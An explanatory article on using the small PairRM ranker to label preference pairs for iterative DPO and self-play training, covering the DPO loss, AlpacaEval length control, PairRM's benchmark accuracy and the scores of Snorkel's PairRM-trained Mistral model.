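# PairRM as a preference oracle in iterative DPO and self-play training

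## What does it mean to train a model on its own ranked answers?

PairRM is a language model with 0.4 billion parameters that takes a prompt and two answers and computes how much better the first answer is than the second. During 2024, several open projects used it to label training data for chat models almost twenty times its size. The chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, PairRM ranked them, and training shifted the chat model toward the top-ranked answers. The best-known results are a model from the company Snorkel AI and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an algorithm that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Both drew attention through a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) includes a snapshot of the leaderboard's top fifteen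 systems on 19 March 2024. Three had PairRM in their names, and the list also included several versions of GPT-4 and Claude.

The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained. The *preference oracle* is a person or another model that decides which of two answers is better. A *ranker* is a model that acts as the oracle during training, and a *judge* is a model that scores benchmark answers after training.

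### One prompt, one round

Suppose a prompt asks for help with neater handwriting. The policy picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so four attempts give four different answers. One might be a practice routine, another a paragraph of vague encouragement. The oracle ranks the four answers. The top one is labeled *chosen*, the bottom one is labeled *rejected*, and the middle two are discarded. This is repeated for thousands of other prompts, and minimizing a loss function then raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to its rejected partner. The updated policy then answers a new batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

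Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, named this loop iterative DPO after its loss, Direct Preference Optimization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, had it write four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, scored those answers with a reward model, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. The gain is modest, and because the second run also had more data, it does not isolate the effect of fresh answers. Xu and colleagues started both runs from the same supervised model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started each round from the model the previous round produced, which is what iterative DPO usually means now.

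Pairing the best answer with the worst is appealing because a noisy ranker is least likely to misorder answers when the gap between them is widest. But this pair probably also reflects the ranker's quirks, such as a bias toward long answers, most strongly.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

A ranking is only an order, and training needs a quantity to reduce. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the first beats the second as

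$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The model also rules out circles: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Human preferences do not always behave that way, and Wu and colleagues take this failure as their reason for building SPPO on win probabilities instead.

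The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Engineers fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons, and then ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the policy from before this stage), and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

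Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the second stage. On paper the objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

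with $\pi^*$ the best policy and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. When the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another, it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

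The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen (winning) and rejected (losing) answers. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy generates the whole answer $y$, and the average is taken over all pairs in the training set.

Some invented numbers show what the loss does. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms.

| | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy after some steps | Change |
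|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −120 | −117 | +3 |
| Rejected answer | −115 | −122 | −7 |

Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. After the steps in the table, with $\beta=0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(3-(-7))=1$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$. The rejected answer was initially about 150 times more likely than the chosen one under the policy, and now the chosen answer is about 150 times more likely. Each pair's gradient is weighted by how wrong the policy's implied ranking still is, and this pair's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

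With $\beta=0.01$ the same movement would have brought the loss down only to 0.644, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference before the loss becomes small. The loss depends on how much the policy has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, compared with the reference, and not on how probable the chosen answer is. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12, the difference would still be 10 and the loss would still be 0.313. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the policy becomes less likely to write the chosen answer, a weakness that Wu and colleagues cite in favour of a different loss.

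In an iterative run, the reference often changes too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such loops, sets the reference in each round to the policy at the start of that round. $\beta$ then limits drift within a round, but the penalty does not include drift from earlier rounds.

### Why use the policy's own answers?

The loss does not require the answers to come from the policy. In their basic pipeline, Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model and have people label them, but they add that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets, in which another model may have written the answers. For that case they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen answers, to narrow the mismatch between the reference model and the data. An *on-policy pair*, two answers from the policy itself, avoids the mismatch. Intuitively, this helps because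 lowering the probability of an answer that the policy would never have written does little to improve the answers it does write.

Experiments at Google DeepMind support the intuition, with conditions. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on pairs drawn continually from the current policy. Both arms used the same DPO-like loss. The on-policy arm's labels came from a preference model fitted to the same human comparisons that the other arm trained on directly, so neither had extra human information. At equal KL distance from the starting model, the on-policy arm generally did better. Its peak performance was higher on all four datasets, clearly so for summarization and helpfulness but less clearly for the other two. Larger policies did not close the gap, and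 neither the fixed dataset's coverage nor the quality of its answers convincingly explained it. The fixed-data arm did improve when its answers resembled those of the starting policy. A round of iterative DPO supplies such data, because it trains on one batch drawn from the policy as the round begins.

In both arms, quality rose and then fell during training. The fall is *over-optimization*, in which the policy keeps improving on the measure it trains on but gets worse on a better measure, in this experiment a separate "golden" preference model. On-policy sampling raised the peak, but quality still declined afterward.

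In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy sampling helps most when the reference model gives the best answers little probability, because repeated sampling lets the policy move toward them in stages. Losses that push down the probability of bad answers, such as DPO's, add a separate benefit. If the best answers are already likely under the reference model, ordinary supervised training on fixed data can do well. A chat model that has already been carefully tuned may be closer to this easier case, so on-policy sampling may not explain all of the PairRM-trained models' gains.

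### Who does the ranking?

Each round of training produces new answers that need new labels, so a cheap oracle is attractive. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of labels from large commercial models at $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. SPPO used 60,000 prompts. Comparing every pair among four answers takes six comparisons per prompt, so at those rates labeling the full set would cost roughly $2,000 with models and $108,000 with humans. A ranker with 0.4 billion parameters runs on the project's own hardware and adds little to the compute needed to sample from a 7-billion-parameter policy.

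Human labels were not obviously better either. In the same AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used other prompts and included experts among the raters, reported agreement above 80% between strong models and people, about the same as between the experts.

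So a large model was the natural substitute. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a method from early 2024 in which a language model picks the better of two fresh samples at every training step. Direct Nash Optimization, a contemporary of SPPO, used GPT-4 to score each answer and also mixed GPT-4's own answers into the training data. This makes training dependent on a stronger commercial model. A subtler problem arises if GPT-4 labels the training pairs and a version of GPT-4 then judges the benchmark, because the policy has been trained on preferences from the same family of models that evaluates it.

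The other option was to let the policy rank its own answers. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and a small set of human-written prompts and answers. To teach the model to grade, they added examples of answers scored out of five. A model fine-tuned on the human-written set produced these scores, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each one three times, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The advantage over a frozen ranker like PairRM is that the grader can improve along with the policy, and Yuan and colleagues report that it did. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which they took as a sign that the training mainly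 helped the model use knowledge it already had.

A policy may not rank its own answers well, at least when it uses its implicit reward. This reward is the $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ term in the loss above, and a DPO-trained policy can label new pairs with it. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with a separately trained reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The two were equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The separate model also gave better results in iterative DPO with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. From a starting score of 10.09% on AlpacaEval, two rounds reached 13.86% with the separate model and 11.13% with the implicit reward. These results support keeping the ranker separate from the policy, but they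 do not refute Yuan and colleagues, whose policy graded its answers in words against a rubric. The later theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* covers a third version, in which the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives its own answer, so training makes likely answers likelier.

A preference oracle is largely unnecessary for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but no such program exists for handwriting advice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since updated), devotes much of its space to training with such checks, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

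### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its length correction

Most of the claims about PairRM-trained models rest on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Its makers collected its 805 prompts from five public test sets to resemble what visitors typed into a demo chatbot. The prompts are mostly simple requests in English, with few hard problems. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with its own. It receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities over the 805 prompts is the *raw win rate*. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by construction.

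The raw number is easy to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it rose to 64.3%. Their remedy was to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

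$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the general quality of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect, and the tanh makes extra length count for less and less. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. To get the *length-controlled (LC) win rate*, one fits all three terms, removes the middle one, and averages the predictions over the prompts.

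Suppose, again with invented figures, that the quality term is −1.2, the difficulty term is zero, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The predicted chance of a win is 36% with length included and 23% without it. For models that write short answers, the correction raises the win rate. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

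In the verbosity test, the range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the evidence of improvement is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). It was still possible to cheat by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving alone those that did well at about the baseline's length. This raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9% under the plain regression, and to 12.2% after the designers added a penalty on the length coefficient.

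The correction covers only length. Dubois and colleagues name two other known biases that they left uncorrected, a preference for lists and models' preference for their own output, and they note that the same regression could include more features. A policy that learns a style GPT-4 Turbo favours keeps the full benefit as long as that style does not depend on length. The adjustment can also be too strict, since a longer answer is sometimes better because of its extra content, and the regression cannot distinguish useful detail from padding.

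The PairRM literature also uses three other benchmarks as checks. Arena-Hard, introduced by Li, Chiang and colleagues in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), consists of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, from coding to role-play, on which GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten. It struggles to separate models of similar quality. Among twenty leading models, Li and colleagues found that it could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval's LC win rate and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems with known answers, so its score does not depend on a judge's preferences.

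## What does PairRM compute, and how accurate is it?

PairRM was originally built to choose among the answers of different models, not to train one. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) ran eleven open chat models on a large set of instructions and had ChatGPT compare the answers. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of the test instructions, so picking the best answer for each prompt should beat relying on any one model. Their system used a ranker, PairRanker, and a second model that merged the top three answers into one. The merged answers had an average rank of 3.2 among twelve methods, against 3.9 for the best individual model. PairRanker's selections, without merging, also beat every individual model.

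Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker to predict which of two answers was closer to a reference answer, according to automatic text-similarity measures such as BERTScore. PairRM, which LLM-Blender released in October 2023, uses the same pairwise design but learns instead from comparisons in which a person or a model preferred one answer to the other.

### From two answers to one number

Most reward models read a prompt and one answer, and output a score. PairRM reads the prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, as a single sequence, with a marker before each of the three texts. The network is DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft *encoder*. An encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on all the other tokens, before and after it, so the words of one answer affect how the network represents the other. Jiang and colleagues argue that this helps when both answers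 come from good models and differ only subtly, a case in which even people struggle to grade one answer without seeing the other.

In their design, the vector at each marker stands for the text that follows it. A small network combines the prompt's vector with the first answer's vector and outputs a number $a$, then does the same for the second answer and outputs $b$. The relative score is the difference, and the logistic function turns it into a win probability:

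$$s(y,y') = a-b, \qquad P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big).$$

A score of 0.5 gives a preference probability of 62%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that $a$ is not a fixed reward for an answer but also depends on the answer it is compared with. PairRM's preferences can therefore be cyclic, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

The probability $\sigma(a-b)$ may not match the share of people who would prefer the first answer. The loss that Jiang and colleagues published for PairRanker applies the logistic function to $a$ and $b$ separately, which does not force such a match. Accuracy tests check only which answer got the higher score, so they can't show whether the probability matches that share.

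Swapping the two answers should change only the sign of $s$, but the encoder represents each token's position, so the two orders may give inconsistent scores. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this inconsistency, and their default ranking method scores every pair in both orders.

### The PairRM score and its cost

A training round needs one number per answer. For $K$ answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt, the *PairRM score* of answer $y_i$ is its average relative score against the whole set:

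$$\bar{s}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_i,y_k).$$

In an invented example with three answers, A beats B by 1.0, A beats C by 0.4, and C beats B by 0.2. If each answer's comparison with itself counts as zero, the average scores are 0.47 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.40 for B. Iterative DPO then uses A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one.

The three scores add up to zero, as they always will if swapping two answers changes only the sign of their comparison score. A PairRM score therefore ranks an answer only against the others in its set. A very good answer among other very good answers scores near zero, and the average over a policy's own samples stays at zero however much the policy improves. Measuring progress between rounds with PairRM requires comparing the new answers with a fixed set of old ones.

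Five answers make 10 unordered pairs, so a round of 20,000 prompts takes 200,000 comparisons, or 400,000 if each pair is run in both orders. A reward model that scores answers one at a time would need 100,000 passes. The gap widens with more answers per prompt, since 16 answers make 120 pairs. Jiang and colleagues also describe a shortcut that compares the current best answer with each remaining one, which takes only four comparisons for five answers. It finds the top answer but not the bottom one, which a DPO pair also needs. In their experiments, summing the scores over all pairs gave the best rankings.

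The total computation is still small for a model of this size. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. If the prompt has 100 tokens and each answer 400, then 200,000 comparisons take about $1.4\times10^{17}$ operations. Sampling the 100,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about $5.6\times10^{17}$. PairRM therefore adds roughly a quarter to the arithmetic, or half if it compares each pair in both orders. It adds less to the running time, because an encoder processes all its tokens at once while the policy generates its answers one token at a time.

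### Answers longer than 412 tokens

PairRM truncates long answers. LLM-Blender's model card gives a maximum of 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each of the two answers, or 2,048 in total. The limits for the earlier PairRanker were 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each answer.

English text averages roughly four characters per token, so 412 tokens is about 1,650 characters. PairRM would process about 60% of a 2,700-character answer (around 450 words), and the remaining 1,000 characters or so would not affect the score. If a worked solution starts soundly but reaches a wrong conclusion, the error may fall after the cutoff. PairRM also cannot directly reward length beyond the cutoff, which matters for explaining why models trained with it write long answers.

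The limit is a design choice that the approach doesn't require. The code for Better-PairRM, a later variant from another developer, keeps the first 670 tokens of each answer, or about 2,700 characters.

### What PairRM learned from

The model card lists six training datasets:

- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries
- OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, between answers that a model wrote after searching the web
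- Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue
- conversations and votes from Chatbot Arena
- a set of synthetic instruction-following pairs
- UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers to varied instructions

Not all six training datasets are human-preference data, although the model card describes them that way. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and the fifth dataset is labeled synthetic in its title. PairRM has therefore learned GPT-4's preferences as well as people's, though the card does not give the proportion. This means PairRM is not fully independent of the GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval 2.0.

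### The favorable results

PairRM did well for its size in LLM-Blender's own tests. On the pairwise test set of Auto-J, which covers eight kinds of task including summarization, code and creative writing, PairRM agreed with the reference labels 59.1% of the time. UltraRM-13B, a reward model with more than thirty times as many parameters, reached 59.9%, and GPT-4 reached 61.9%. These scores are better than they look, because models can score well below 50% on this test. ChatGPT scored 42.7% and Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 29.0%. PairRM came within about five points of GPT-4 on every kind of task except code, where it trailed by 11 points.

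Two further tests on the model card gave similar results. On comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, PairRM scored 84.6%, UltraRM-13B 83.7% and GPT-4 88.7%. On human judgments of MT-Bench answers, PairRM scored 59.0%, UltraRM-13B 56.0% and GPT-4 63.9%, compared with 34% for random guessing.

PairRM also does well at judging summaries. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, includes a test set of 9,000 human comparisons from OpenAI's summarization work, which centers on "TL;DR" summaries of Reddit posts. PairRM agreed with the human choice 71.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 66.7% for GPT-4o.

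But PairRM had trained on data from the same summarization project, while GPT-4 was presumably working from a general prompt. Lambert and colleagues raise this problem for their older test sets as a group, noting that PairRM and some other high scorers had trained on the matching training data. The result shows that a model with 0.4 billion parameters can learn one group of annotators' taste in summaries, but it is much weaker evidence of how PairRM handles kinds of comparison it wasn't trained on.

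### RewardBench

RewardBench was a harder test. Each item has a prompt and two answers, and people have checked that one answer is better for a reason such as a bug or factual error in the other. A model passes if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues tested LLM-Blender's *PairRM-hf*, the same ranker packaged for a standard software library. The table compares it with UltraRM-13B and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024 that scores one answer at a time and was the top open model in Lambert and colleagues' results.

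| Category | Pairs | PairRM | UltraRM-13B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 90.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 52.2% | 55.5% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | 40.1% | 56.0% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 49.0% | 62.4% | 97.3% |
| Older test sets | about 17,200 | 69.6% | 72.9% | 74.3% |

PairRM does well on Chat, where the two answers usually differ a lot in quality. One subset, for example, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker early chat model. On Chat Hard, its average score is statistically indistinguishable from chance. That average is misleading because PairRM is clearly better than chance on some subsets and clearly worse on one.

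Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a 2023 test set designed to fool language models acting as evaluators. Its "Natural" subset contains ordinary comparisons. In the four adversarial subsets, the worse answer has some superficial appeal. The remaining 37 pairs in Chat Hard are MT-Bench answers with similar grades.

| Subset | Pairs | The worse answer | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | has a grade of 5–6, against 7–8 | 64.9% | 86.5% |
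| Natural | 100 | is worse in an ordinary way | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | responds to a similar prompt | 42.5% | 67.9% |
| GPTInst | 92 | responds to a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote | 31.5% | 77.2% |
| GPTOut | 47 | is an unhelpful response from GPT-4 | 57.4% | 66.0% |
| Manual | 46 | is a trap that people curated by hand | 50.0% | 69.6% |

PairRM gets 136 of 319 pairs right (43%) across the four adversarial subsets and 102 of 137 (74%) across the other two.

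GPTInst is the most informative subset. For example, if a prompt asks how a left-handed child can avoid smudging ink, the better answer might give two plain but relevant tips, while the worse one is a fluent, well-organized guide to choosing a fountain pen. A ranker that could not detect which answer followed the instruction would be right about half the time. PairRM was right in 29 of 92 cases, a result so low that chance alone would very rarely produce it, so some feature of the wrong answers must lead PairRM to prefer them. Polish is the obvious candidate, since these answers look good and fail only because they address the wrong prompt, but the test does not separate polish from length, formatting or other surface features.

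This was a common failing in 2024. UltraRM-13B scored 43.5% on GPTInst, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used as an evaluator, scored 21.7%. OpenAssistant's reward model, which uses the same DeBERTa encoder as PairRM but scores one answer at a time, scored 7.6%. PairRM is far better than this model, the closest one of its size, but different training data could explain the gap just as easily as processing the answers together. Good results don't require processing them together, since ArmoRM doesn't do so and had the highest overall score among the open models, 89.0. An 8-billion-parameter pairwise model built on Llama 3 came second with 85.7, and PairRM scored 59.2.

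### Safety and reasoning

PairRM's safety score is below chance because it usually ranks a compliant answer above a refusal, even when refusing is correct. It ranked the refusal higher in 1 out of 100 cases for offensive requests, 9 out of 100 for dangerous requests, and about 36% of cases on two other sets of requests that a model should refuse. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where answering is correct, it scored 95.2%. Although its training data included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it scored 49.2% on the matching test set.

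Size does not seem to be the cause. The variant Better-PairRM scored 83.2% on Safety, more than double the original, but it did worse on Chat Hard, at 39.3%, and its GPTInst score fell to 14.1%. Whatever the developer changed improved the handling of refusals but made the model more likely to prefer wrong answers that look appealing.

The reasoning score combines results on code and mathematics, which differ widely. Given correct and buggy versions of the same program, PairRM chose the correct one 60% to 68% of the time, depending on the programming language. These pairs often differ by only a token or two, so this is respectable for a small general-purpose encoder. On mathematics it scored 33.3%, so it ranked the wrong solution higher two times out of three.

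PairRM's below-chance score on the mathematics pairs may be due to a confound. The correct solution in each pair is a human-written reference and the incorrect one comes from a language model, so a ranker that scores language-model writing higher would get most pairs wrong without evaluating any mathematics. UltraRM-13B also scored below chance, at 45.4%, but ArmoRM scored 98.7%, so the pairs are not inherently hard to tell apart. Whether or not the confound explains its score, PairRM is a poor source of labels for mathematical answers.

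### How far the tests match the job

None of these tests closely resembles a training round, where PairRM compares answers from one policy to the same prompt. Polished answers to the wrong question should be rare there, so 31.5% probably underestimates how often its labels are right. The 90.2% on Chat is probably an overestimate, because samples from one policy are much closer in quality than answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The Natural subset (78.0%) and MT-Bench Hard (64.9%) seem like better guides, although MT-Bench Hard has only 37 pairs.

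Comparing each of five answers with several of the others and averaging the results gives a more reliable ranking than relying on single comparisons, as long as the errors are random. If PairRM favors polished answers in every comparison, averaging does not reduce that bias, and it carries over into the DPO pairs.

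## What did Snorkel's iterative DPO model do, and what did its score show?

Snorkel AI sells software that helps companies build training data for their own models. In January 2024 it released Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from PairRM's rankings of its own answers. The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the French company Mistral AI had already tuned to follow instructions. The model card from Snorkel AI describes each round of training in four steps:

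1. The current policy writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. PairRM ranks the five answers.
3. DPO trains the policy with the top answer as chosen and the bottom answer as rejected.
4. The updated policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

Snorkel ran three rounds. According to Wu and colleagues, who copied the setup for SPPO, each round used a different third of the prompts to avoid overfitting. In total, the policy generated about 300,000 answers, of which 120,000 formed 60,000 training pairs.

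Snorkel took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, not the answers, so the policy never trained on text from a stronger model. GPT-4's ratings still had some indirect influence through PairRM. PairRM had already trained on similar prompts, which probably improved its labels.

Snorkel first tried reinforcement learning. In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), engineer Hoang Tran recalls that the loss sometimes exploded and the model became very repetitive. DPO avoided both problems and cost less to run.

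### What Snorkel wanted to demonstrate

The project advertised a different product, Snorkel's data-labeling software. In the model card, Snorkel argues that most companies need to adapt a general model to their own use, and that building a model to rank answers is easier than writing a large set of good long answers by hand. A small, specialized ranker could then guide a much larger model. In a release post on 24 January, Snorkel AI (2024) described how this would work for customers. A company's staff would use the software to label data with rules, those labels would train a custom reward model, and the reward model would label pairs for DPO.

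Snorkel used PairRM in place of the custom reward model because it judged an off-the-shelf ranker sufficient for AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction-following. The experiment is good evidence that a small ranker can change the behavior of a much larger policy. It is much weaker evidence for Snorkel's commercial claim, because it didn't use a specialized ranker. Tran gives the example of a bank that requires its chatbot never to give anything resembling personal financial advice. A ranker can raise an average win rate while getting many pairs wrong, but far fewer wrong labels are acceptable when the chatbot must never break a rule. By April, Tran had written that Snorkel would likely not use PairRM for customers.

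In the model card, the Snorkel team also commented on Self-Rewarding Language Models, which had appeared a few days earlier. They wrote that letting a policy grade itself may work for general-purpose models, but that in their experience most business uses need a separate reward model guided by subject experts. They did not publish a comparison. They warned that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Training on PairRM's rankings is unlikely to have added any, because PairRM tends to rank compliant answers above refusals.

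### A raw win rate of 30.22%

The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 14.72% for the starting model to 30.22% after three rounds. That score put Snorkel's model third on the leaderboard at publication and first among models built on an open base. The release post's claim of second place, behind only GPT-4 Turbo, matches a separate entry that added best-of-16 reranking and scored 34.86%.

Doubling the win rate of an already tuned chat model is a large gain, and the training needed no new human labels. But in the raw win rates that Wu and colleagues list, Snorkel's model ranks above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (22.1%), the June 2023 version (15.8%) and Claude 2 (17.2%). It would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model gave better answers than all three. With length control, both versions of GPT-4 are ahead, at 35.3% and 30.2% against Snorkel's 26.4%.

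### Scores on other tests

Wu and colleagues evaluated the released model alongside their own. Their results give a broader picture than the one number Snorkel advertised.

| Measure | Starting model | Snorkel's model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 14.72% | 30.22% | +15.50 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, LC win rate | 17.11% | 26.39% | +9.28 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,676 | 2,736 | +63% |
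| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 20.7 | +8.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.51 | 7.58 | +0.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.93% | 36.77% | −5.16 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 59.15% | 60.83% | +1.68 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.85% | 70.86% | +4.01 |

The LC win rate better measures the improvement on AlpacaEval. A nine-point gain remains after correcting for length, so GPT-4 Turbo did not prefer the new answers only because they were longer.

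The Arena-Hard result makes it unlikely that the gain was limited to AlpacaEval's mostly simple prompts. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so sampling error is around two points on each score, and a difference of eight is very unlikely to be noise. But Arena-Hard also uses a GPT-4 judge, and this score is not corrected for length. If the policy had learned a style that GPT-4 models rate highly, its scores would have risen on both benchmarks.

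The MT-Bench difference is too small to show an improvement. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which also repeated Snorkel's recipe, reports 7.64 for the same starting model that Wu and colleagues scored at 7.51. That gap of 0.13 is almost twice the supposed improvement.

The drop on GSM8K is about 68 of the test's 1,319 problems, more than chance would readily explain. PairRM ranks mathematical answers poorly, so training on its labels may have made the policy worse at math. The test's format may also explain the drop. Each question follows five worked examples, and a program extracts the final number, so a policy that drifts from the examples' format can lose points without reasoning any worse. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", meaning that training toward preferences can reduce general ability.

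Scores on the multiple-choice tests rose, slightly on MMLU and by four points on TruthfulQA, so the policy lost no factual knowledge that these tests can detect. It gained little knowledge either, as one would expect when the only training text is the policy's own. A win rate can double while knowledge barely changes, and this is not unique to Snorkel's model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction-following.

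All the preference scores in the table come from GPT-4 models. Snorkel's model card reports no human ratings, and Wu and colleagues chose GPT-4 over human evaluation because it is easier to scale and reproduce. These results therefore don't show how much people would prefer the new answers.

### Snorkel's own warning about length

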